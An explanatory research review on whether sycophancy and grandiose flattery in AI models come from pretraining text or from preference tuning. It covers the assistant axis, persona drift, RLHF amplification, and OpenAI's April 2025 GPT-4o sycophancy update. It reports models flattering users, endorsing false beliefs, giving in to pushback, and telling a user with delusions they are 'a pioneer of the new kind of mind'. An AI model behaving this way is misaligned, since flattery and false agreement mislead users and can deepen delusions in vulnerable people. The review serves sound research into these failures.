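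The team used Claude to draw up 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester, prophet and ghost. For each role they had five instructions telling the model to play it, and they combined these with 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role. Another language model checked whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that passed. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The assistant axis is the difference between the two:

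axis = average for the default assistant − average over all the fully played roles

Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which end was the assistant. This direction was close to the assistant axis in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the nearest end, but it was far from either end on the other main directions.

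In Gemma, "prophet" was one of the five roles furthest from the assistant's end. In both Gemma and Llama, "zealot" and "narcissist" were among the roles least similar to the default assistant. A cult leader could fairly be described as all three, so these assistants, in their ordinary state, are very unlike one.

To test whether the axis existed before assistant training, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, using an axis taken from the tuned version of each model. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers had them continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the results into categories.

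When the researchers steered towards the assistant's end, the base models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals. They mentioned being friendly, kind and helpful more often, and a spiritual or religious purpose significantly less often. Gemma also called itself energetic, outgoing or enthusiastic less often.

### Coaches without prophets

Someone who thinks the style is inherited can point to the therapists and consultants in the base-model result. Lu and colleagues also mention coaches in their summary of it. Therapists and coaches are paid to focus on one person, and much of their writing reassures the reader directly. If the assistant grew out of these characters, its habit of validating people would be unsurprising. Self-help text also overlaps heavily with coaching and therapy writing, so part of the assistant's manner could come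 from milder self-help text.

The same result counts against the more dramatic version of the hypothesis. Spiritual purpose became less common towards the assistant's end, and so did enthusiasm in Gemma, although recruiters and seminar speakers need plenty of enthusiasm. The word "coach" can also mean a sports coach rather than a self-help coach. The evidence fits a calm professional better than someone who would tell the baker that she had founded a new branch of economics.

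The other end of the axis looks more promising as evidence. Lu and colleagues told the tuned models to play roles close to the assistant, such as researcher or engineer, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" while steering them away from the assistant's end. With moderate steering, the models often stopped identifying as an AI and claimed to be the role. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Llama, playing a planner, called itself Ka'zion and spoke of the whispers of the cosmos. Qwen, playing an instructor, described itself as "the echo that lets *you* sing your own song". Playing a mentor, it described a childhood in small-town Alabama and a lifetime of answering "You can't" with "Watch me."

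Those last two lines could easily have come from a motivational talk. On a reading that favors the pretraining explanation, later training has made the assistant less likely to use certain inspirational and spiritual voices but has not removed them, and anything that weakens the effect of that training might bring them back. The assistant's calm default and its occasional grandiosity would then both come from characters in the corpus.

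But the way Lu and colleagues built the axis may account for some of the mysticism. Steering away from the assistant means adding the average of all the played roles, which include many ghosts, bards and sea monsters. A list of ordinary roles, such as plumbers and tax inspectors, might have produced a different voice. The questions were also about the speaker's identity, so most of the grand claims were about the model itself. A model that calls itself a guardian of the cosmos won't necessarily exaggerate the importance of a user's ideas.

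The characters at the far end don't show which genre is responsible either. Bards, ghosts and tricksters belong more to fantasy novels and folklore than to recruitment seminars. Like the techno-thriller plot in Brooks's conversation, they might still appear if self-help books were removed from the pretraining data.

The claim that the axis came from pretraining has a subtler problem. The researchers extracted the axis from tuned models before using it on base models, so the experiment shows how a direction taken from a tuned model affects its base model. They also ran the base version of Gemma on role-playing answers written by the tuned version and found nearly the same arrangement of roles, with the main direction matching at a cosine similarity of 0.93 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Some agreement was likely, though, because both versions processed the same text. The experiments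 are good evidence that base models already distinguish these characters, but weaker evidence that a base model on its own would treat "assistant or not" as the most important difference between them.

### When a conversation drifts

The inheritance view can explain real flattery only if the hidden voices reappear without a researcher editing the activations. Lu and colleagues tested this by having one of three other language models play the user, while the target model had no special instructions. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI.

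The models stayed close to the assistant's end of the axis in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift, and it happened in all three target models, whichever model played the user.

The user's latest message was the main influence on the drift, which was less gradual than that word suggests. A statistical model that used only that message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Messages in which users disclosed distress, asked what it feels like to be an AI, or complained that the model was hiding behind its training tended to move replies away from the assistant's end. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or practical advice kept replies near it.

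In one conversation with Qwen, the user became convinced that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user pushed back, it moved away from the assistant persona and eventually told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". This is a clear example of grandiose validation, and the user had not used a trick prompt to get it.

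The researchers then replayed the user's messages while preventing the activations from moving too far from the assistant's end. They used a rule they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activations, v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it. The rule changes the activations only when the position falls below the threshold τ, adding just enough of the axis to return it to τ. With the cap, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in measured terms and did not encourage the delusion.

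Holding the model's position on the axis steady changed the grandiose reply considerably, which makes it more likely that the position helped to cause it. But this is a single case study, and an intervention can suppress a behaviour without acting on its original cause. In a separate test, capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that used a villainous role by nearly 60 percent with no loss of general ability, so it also affects behaviour unrelated to flattery.

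Drift also explains some cases of grandiosity better than others. It fits the users in the delusional logs, many of whom discussed cosmic or spiritual matters with a chatbot at length. It doesn't explain the baker's case, because she asked a practical question about text messages, and requests like that kept the models close to the assistant's end of the axis. If an assistant inflates her plan in its first reply, either grandiosity is part of the default character or the axis doesn't capture it. An inheritance theory needs a separate explanation for her case, such as the bundling of warmth with inflated praise.

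### A sycophancy direction from early pretraining

Lu and colleagues worked backwards from finished assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) instead follows one model forwards through pretraining. The model is OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. The researchers looked in 17 of these copies, from 4.2 billion tokens to the end of pretraining at about 6.1 trillion, for persona vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

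Earlier researchers had found persona vectors by instructing a tuned model to behave in a certain way. For base models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a man called Alex and had the model complete sentences about what he would do in various situations. In one version, Alex has an almost pathological need to please people and agrees with whatever they believe. In the other, he prides himself on intellectual honesty. In one situation, a friend asks whether a new business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes.

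The researchers used 20 situations and five ways of describing Alex. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for whether the text made sense, and the researchers discarded any that scored too low on either. The direction was the difference in average activations between the remaining pleasing and honest continuations. To test it, they steered the model on 20 new, neutral prompts and measured how far the sycophancy score rose above its unsteered level.

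The method failed to find a sycophancy direction at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens because the model could not yet write coherently enough. It worked at 12.6 billion tokens, where steering with the direction raised the sycophancy score by 12 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues place this within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The direction may have existed earlier, because the method can't find it until the model can write usable text.

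Adding a large arbitrary vector to a model's activations can disrupt its writing in many ways, so the researchers ran two controls. In one, they used a random vector of the same length. In the other, they kept the same continuations but shuffled the labels that marked them as pleasing or honest, and computed the direction as before. Neither control raised sycophancy, and in most cases both lowered it slightly. The effect therefore depends on the difference between pleasing and honest text.

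The size of the effect was erratic. It rose to 42 points at 415 billion tokens and was 16 at the end of pretraining, and at several early points it was too small to distinguish from chance. The directions also changed considerably. For the four traits, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is much higher than for two random directions but well below the 1 of a direction that stayed the same.

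Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied the directions from pretraining to the tuned versions of OLMo-3. The table shows how many points steering added to the sycophancy score. The last row uses a new direction extracted from each tuned model.

| Source of the direction | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model at 12.6 billion tokens | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Base model at 2.97 trillion tokens | 9.1 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
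| Finished base model | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| The tuned model itself | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |

A sycophancy direction taken from the model less than one percent of the way through pretraining still makes the finished assistant more sycophantic, although it has less than a quarter of the effect of the assistant's own direction. The pattern was broadly the same in a second model, Apertus-8B. The direction from its earliest available copy had no clear effect on the tuned version, but directions from later copies raised the sycophancy score by 20 to 30 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the persona and that later training mainly strengthens or weakens it, with most of the weakening happening during preference tuning by DPO.

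The evidence that sycophancy is suppressed is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The effect clearly falls after DPO in the last row of the table, but two of the three directions from pretraining have a slightly larger effect after DPO than before.

A more basic problem is that all these figures are differences between steered and unsteered scores. If preference tuning made the ordinary assistant more sycophantic, its unsteered score would rise, leaving less room for steering to increase it. The difference would shrink even though users were getting more flattery. So the fall from 41.5 to 26.1 doesn't show that preference tuning reduced everyday flattery, and it isn't evidence against the view that preference tuning causes it.

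### From a direction to a genre

Even if the direction does form early and last, it might have formed just as early in a model trained without any sales pitches. A model needs to represent flattery to predict what is said by courtiers in historical novels, nervous employees in office comedies, or forum members who want to be liked, and most of this text has nothing to do with self-help or recruitment. Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave the question of which pretraining data form the directions to future work.

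The sycophancy they measured also differs considerably from grandiose validation. They used a judge to identify text that told people what they wanted to hear instead of the truth. When the researchers sorted the sycophantic continuations using categories from ELEPHANT, emotional validation was rare throughout pretraining. One steered continuation from an early copy described Alex as having "the greatest potential for achievement", which sounds like self-help writing, but a single example doesn't establish a pattern.

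Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found directions for evil and rudeness at the same early point in pretraining, and versions of both from later in pretraining could still steer the final assistant. Yet assistants rarely threaten or insult their users. An early, durable direction therefore shows that a model can take on a character if something pushes it that way, but it is little evidence of how often the assistant does so by default.

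Experiments that plant a character in pretraining text suggest that whether an assistant takes on that character depends largely on later training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) agree with Marks and colleagues that an ordinary assistant is a blend of whatever voices the corpus contains. But when they added the reflections of an invented, principled character to a pretraining corpus, the benefits shrank if the sample answers in later training didn't match that character. A corpus full of motivational speakers might likewise have little effect on an assistant if its later training didn't include answers in their style.

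## The case that later training produces the style

The rival explanation is that assistants learn to flatter from raters' preferences or from the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning. Good experimental evidence supports both, although most of it concerns agreement with the user rather than grandiose praise.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. The model was right about 71 percent of the time on new pairs, roughly as often as a large neural network trained for the purpose. With everything else equal, a single feature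 changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors.

The same ranking gives little support to the idea that raters want answers that sound like a motivational speaker. "Authoritative" and "empathetic" came near the top, but "motivating" and "optimistic" came near the bottom. None of the features was praise for the user, so the analysis can't show how raters would have judged a grandiose answer.

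Anthropic trained the preference model behind Claude 2 partly on human choices like these. Sharma and colleagues used the model to score three answers to each of 266 misconceptions: a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The model scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction over the endorsement, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

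Optimizing answers for this preference model had mixed effects. As reinforcement learning went on, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback on a piece of writing based on whether the user claimed to like it. Of these tests, this one is closest to the baker's case. But when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two other kinds of sycophancy became less common. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

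Raters seem to like a gentle style when the subject is personal. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of ELEPHANT, compares the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, but did not accept the user's framing more often. The published version also reports that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. A model tuned on these choices would learn to reassure people and to hedge, so the choices explain warmth better than grandiosity.

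Agreement is often right, so a preference for it is a problem only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, equally agreeable or less so.

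| Dataset | More (%) | Equal (%) | Less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

Raters chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was warranted, such as when users made valid claims about their own work.

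One category in this study, unsupported claims that users make about themselves, is close to grandiose validation. Only Community Alignment had enough examples to analyse, and its raters tended to prefer the less agreeable answer, by a margin of 7.7 points. Those raters would have discouraged an assistant from confirming that someone was a genius. But the baker had made no such claim, and raters may react differently when the assistant offers the compliment first.

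When a language model does the rating, the written criteria it applies may unintentionally encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values they thought likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write criteria for each. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised each value, and other copies with criteria that emphasised its opposite.

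After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of replies and the second in 36.9 percent. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still widening at the end. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, at 6 points. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values at random instead, the differences went in both directions, so the results show that badly worded criteria can have this effect, but not that they usually do.

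### How tuning multiplies a preference

A preference of 59 to 41 sounds too mild to produce an assistant that calls a bread discount historic. But a tuned model doesn't simply reproduce the raters' ratio. In the standard form of RLHF, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before preference tuning, and KL measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's. The number β sets the penalty for moving, so a small β means strong optimisation. The best possible solution has an exact form:

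π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of answer y to prompt x is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Now sort the possible answers into grandiose and plain ones, and suppose that every grandiose answer earns Δ more reward than every plain one. Dividing the total probability of the first group by that of the second cancels Z(x) and leaves

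odds of grandiosity after tuning = odds before × exp(Δ / β)

The table applies this to two models that give grandiose answers 2 percent and 1 percent of the time before preference tuning.

| Multiplier exp(Δ / β) | Starting from 2% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 (no effect) | 2% | 1% |
| e³ ≈ 20 | 29% | 17% |
| e⁶ ≈ 403 | 89% | 80% |

Suppose the second model is the first one retrained without the affirmation-heavy genres, and removing them halved its base rate. With a multiplier of e³, the finished assistant would be grandiose in 17 percent of answers instead of 29 percent, which users would notice. With e⁶, the rate would drop only from 89 to 80 percent. The frequency of the style after pretraining therefore matters much less under strong optimisation than under weak optimisation. If raters dislike grandiosity, as in the top row, it nearly disappears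 whatever the corpus contained.

A small preference among raters is enough to produce these multipliers. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference in their rewards. If raters chose the grandiose answer 59 percent of the time, Δ would be ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. A β of 0.12 would then give a multiplier of about e³, and a β of 0.06 about e⁶. If they chose it 52 percent of the time, Δ would be about 0.08, and even the smaller β would raise a base rate of 2 percent to only about 7 percent. Both percentages come from the figures on agreement, and raters might favor grandiose praise more or less than they favor agreement.

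Real training differs from this formula in several ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on the formula and assumes a reward model learned from unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the exact solution. (Its β is the inverse of the β used here.) Actual reward models contain errors that the model being trained can learn to exploit, and developers may stop training well before the optimum. The same network also answers every prompt, so a change that helps on one kind of question can affect its answers to others.

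The most important gap for a rare style is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model writes. If the model makes eight attempts at each prompt and 1 percent of its answers are grandiose, about 8 percent of prompts will get at least one grandiose answer. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, fewer than one prompt in a thousand will. The formula would still predict a large increase, but the raters might hardly ever see the style.

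### When flattery earns a higher reward

Some compliments go down better than others, so the assumption that every grandiose answer earns the same reward is too simple. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for all others. The change in how often the behaviour occurs is then

change in rate = Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the answers of the model before tuning. Tuning makes the behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it tend to have larger exponential weights. Under weak optimisation, this comes down to whether such answers earn a higher reward on average. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest.

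They also work out when raters' choices will produce such a reward. For each pairing of an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and an answer that corrects the mistake, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average over the pairs. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward if and only if this average is positive.

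Flattery can win most comparisons and still fail this test. Suppose raters prefer nine out of ten grandiose answers to a plain one by 60 to 40, but the tenth compares the baker to Einstein and loses 99 times out of 100. Grandiose answers win about 54 percent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so very weak tuning would make grandiosity slightly rarer. Stronger tuning would nearly eliminate the Einstein answer and make the other nine more common, so the assistant would flatter more often overall, and more plausibly.

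Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. As predicted, stronger selection with the same reward model increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

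A modified reward could prevent tuning from increasing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient change is to penalize answers that agree with a user who is wrong, by just enough to keep agreement at its level before tuning. This wouldn't reduce any sycophancy the model already had.

They also conjecture that raters are more biased when they rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, and a stranger is less likely to share the mistake. Something similar probably applies to praise. The baker would enjoy hearing that her plan is historic, but a paid rater would have no reason to care. The researchers didn't test the conjecture, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button does collect users' ratings of answers to their own prompts.

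### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used those ratings more in the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. That night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

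OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, says the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous" because OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a few days later, explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

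OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial is some evidence for the preference-based account. If people like a more flattering model, a developer who relies on their approval will select for flattery in testing as well as in training.

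The episode is strong evidence about what later training can do because comparing two versions of one model holds so much fixed. OpenAI describes its regular updates to GPT-4o as new rounds of later training, which start from a pretrained base model. If both versions came from the same base model, they had learned from the same self-help books and recruitment pitches, so those texts can't explain why one version flattered users much more than the other, or why restoring the earlier version helped.

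It is less clear which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with only the thumbs-up reward removed. It also didn't say whether the "fresher data" included further pretraining. Changes to memory could have contributed without affecting the model's training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI reports that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but says it had no evidence of a broad effect.

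The comparison also explains only the increase in flattery. GPT-4o flattered people before the update, and OpenAI's description implies that the main reward signal was restraining an existing tendency towards sycophancy. That tendency could have come from pretraining, the sample answers, or another of the rewards.

### Warmth in the sample answers

If the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning often begin by congratulating the user on a great question, the model will learn to do the same before any rater has compared two answers. A controlled experiment suggests that warm sample answers can also affect much more than tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer, with more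 empathy, informal language and validation, while keeping its meaning and factual content the same. They then fine-tuned five already tuned models (two Llama models, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o itself) on the rewritten replies, without anyone comparing answers during this extra training.

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when the user added an emotional remark as well. Sadness had an especially strong effect, with a gap of 11.9 points even when the user stated no wrong belief.

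Several checks make it unlikely that fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most informative check, the researchers trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, produced the same effect but more weakly and less consistently.

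The training examples were meant to change only the models' style, but the models also became more willing to endorse false beliefs. A developer who wanted a friendly assistant could get a sycophantic one in the same way, without rewarding sycophancy or deliberately including it in the sample answers. The study's examples may have included some sycophancy by accident, because the instructions for the rewrites asked for validating language and the researchers checked only 50 of the rewrites by hand.

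It is unclear why warmth should bring agreement with it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people in the training text are often warm at the expense of honesty, or that earlier human raters rewarded warmth over correctness. The first is a pretraining explanation and closely resembles the idea that kindness and grandiosity go together in self-help text. But the people who tell comforting untruths in a corpus are mostly friends, relatives and polite colleagues, and removing the self-help would not remove them. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because all five models had already been through assistant training. It also didn't measure grandiose praise.

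### Sycophancy from neutral-looking preference data

Preference tuning can also make an assistant more sycophantic when the preferred answers are no more flattering than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this in the open model OLMo-3-7B. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then objected to the right answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

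In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. No one judged the individual answers, because the developers assumed the large model's would usually be better. Blank and colleagues found that the large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on their test, and they trained new versions of OLMo 3 to isolate the effect of these pairs.

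| Training | Sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12 |
| Plus DPO on the full preference dataset | 32 |
| Plus DPO on the large-model/small-model pairs only | 35 |
| Plus DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6 |

In the bottom two rows, which use identical text, the new model gave in much more often when the large model's answers counted as the better ones, and almost never when the small model's did. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase from DPO, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two sets of answers.

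The answers showed no obvious cause of the sycophancy. A language model judged that 5.9 percent of the preferred answers and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones agreed with a position the user had taken. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6 percent of the time. The researchers also ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the change in the model's activations, and removing the top 60,000 didn't reduce sycophancy. When they trained on randomly chosen pairs, they needed at least 75,000 to produce as much sycophancy as the full preference dataset. The cause seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

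*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in a different dataset. It selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, favouring those in which an instruction to be extremely sycophantic raised a small model's probability of giving the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO on these pairs made models more sycophantic than DPO on a random selection, including models other than the one used to select the pairs. Blank and colleagues reproduced this result, but the same method made little difference on the OLMo 3 pairs, probably because the signal was already present throughout them.

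Tuning on the OLMo 3 preference data more than doubled the rate at which the model gave in, even though the data had looked safe by a measure similar to the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues used. This weakens the argument that tuning on preference data is fairly safe because they found only a mild preference for agreeable answers. A developer would need to check which models wrote the answers as well as what the answers contain.

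Preference tuning did not increase sycophancy in every case. For another open model, Tülu 3, the developers had a language model choose between answers from many different models, and sycophancy fell slightly after DPO. Sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models.

Across 15 versions of OLMo 3, the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the new model's rate. But larger teachers also tended to be more sycophantic, so the new models may have been learning some broader difference between large and small models. The large Qwen model must also have acquired its own habit of giving in at some stage of its training. Transfer between models explains how an assistant might inherit sycophancy from an older one, but it doesn't explain how the first sycophantic model developed the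 habit.

The researchers also did not test praise. If the mechanism works for any consistent difference between two teachers, a grandiose teacher could pass on its grandiosity through answers about spreadsheets and recipes. This is still a guess, but it would be worrying for developers who train on other models' answers.

### What tuning needs from the base model

Someone who favours the pretraining explanation can accept nearly all of this and still argue that tuning only amplifies what the model could already produce. The formula for RLHF multiplies the model's existing probabilities, so a style that starts at zero stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues also write that optimisation "can amplify but does not create" such biases, but they conclude from this that the cause lies in the reward, and therefore in raters' preferences.

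The reply is true of reinforcement learning but, as with the pirate voice, it doesn't explain why an assistant would use the style unasked. It is also less accurate for other methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the sample answers come from outside the model, so they can teach it phrases it would almost never have written on its own. The same is true of DPO when other models write the answers, as they did for OLMo 3. A developer could give an assistant a grandiose voice this way even if that voice was very rare in its pretraining corpus.

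The strength of this reply depends on the size of the multiplier. Suppose that a model starts at a 2 percent rate of grandiosity and that a developer wants the finished assistant to stay below 10 percent. With a multiplier of e³, the base rate would have to fall to about 0.55 percent, so removing the affirmation-heavy genres would have to eliminate nearly three-quarters of the model's initial grandiosity. With e⁶, the base rate would have to fall to about 0.03 percent, a reduction of almost 99 percent. Self-help, sales and cult-like text could conceivably account for three-quarters of a model's grandiosity but are very unlikely to account for 99 percent, given how many thrillers, award speeches and book blurbs would remain.

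The pretraining explanation is strongest if the base model produces the style so rarely that reinforcement learning seldom has a chance to reward it. Removing a genre from the pretraining data could then keep grandiose answers from being reinforced, even if raters would have scored them highly. This would work only if the sample answers used in supervised fine-tuning didn't reintroduce the style, and many developers take those answers from older assistants that already flatter their users.

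## Whether models flatter before they are tuned

If assistants learn flattery from pretraining, base models should flatter at least a little. Researchers began testing this in 2022, and their early results conflicted. Newer studies have settled part of the dispute by comparing copies of the same model saved after each stage of training. Base models already lean towards a user's stated opinions and tend to accept the user's premises, but they reassure people much less than tuned models do.

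### An early dispute about opinions

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested sycophancy with short biographies. In one, Alice introduces herself as a researcher on language processing, says she disagrees with the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, and asks whether the model agrees with it. A model unaffected by users' stated views would side with them about half the time. Large models did so far more often at every amount of RLHF tested, including none. Perez and colleagues thought pretraining text could explain this, since people on forums such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views. Their explanation doesn't involve self-help or sales text.

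The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reported a very different result in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. OpenAI's base model davinci sided with the user 53.7 percent of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5 percent, and larger models were no more sycophantic than small ones. A reader with access to the unreleased base version of GPT-4 got 56.7 percent. In an earlier run by nostalgebraist, the tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 sided with the user more than 90 percent of the time, but text-davinci-001, also tuned, did so only about 60 percent of the time.

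Readers suggested several reasons for the mismatch. Perez's team had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable of the two, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. A model that gave the agreeing answer a probability of 55 percent every time would score 100 percent on the count and 55 percent on the average. But nostalgebraist got similar results with the counting method. Adding the words "I believe the best answer is" to the prompt, as Anthropic had done, raised davinci's score to 56.7 percent and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6 percent.

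Another suggestion was that Anthropic's model with zero steps of RLHF was not a raw base model. In earlier work, the company had trained its models before RLHF to behave as though every prompt began with 14 conversations featuring a polite, helpful assistant. The same training could have made this model agreeable. Perez replied that the study had not used this step, so the suggestion is probably wrong.

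Differences between the companies' training text therefore remain a possible cause, though nobody outside the companies could check. OpenAI's models may have been the unusual ones. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) note in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models in 2023, and that instruction tuning increased it.

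### How far a claim moves an answer

A user's claim changes a model's answer only if its influence outweighs the model's confidence. Yao and colleagues argue that studies which only count changed answers mix up that influence with the model's confidence. To separate the two, they tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies) from five lineages of open models, each with a base model and one or more tuned versions. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each letter.

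The gap measures how far the model's own answer is ahead of the answer in the claim, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes:

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(named answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after the claim

The model flips when the named answer becomes its first choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap between the two answers. In this invented example, each pair of percentages gives the probability of the model's own answer, then that of the named answer.

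| Model | Before | Gap | After | Gap | Push | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 / 25 | 0.69 | 36 / 49 | −0.31 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tuned | 96 / 1 | 4.56 | 81 / 17 | 1.56 | 3.0 | No |

The claim moved the tuned model three times as far as the other model, but a researcher who counted only flips would call the tuned model less sycophantic.

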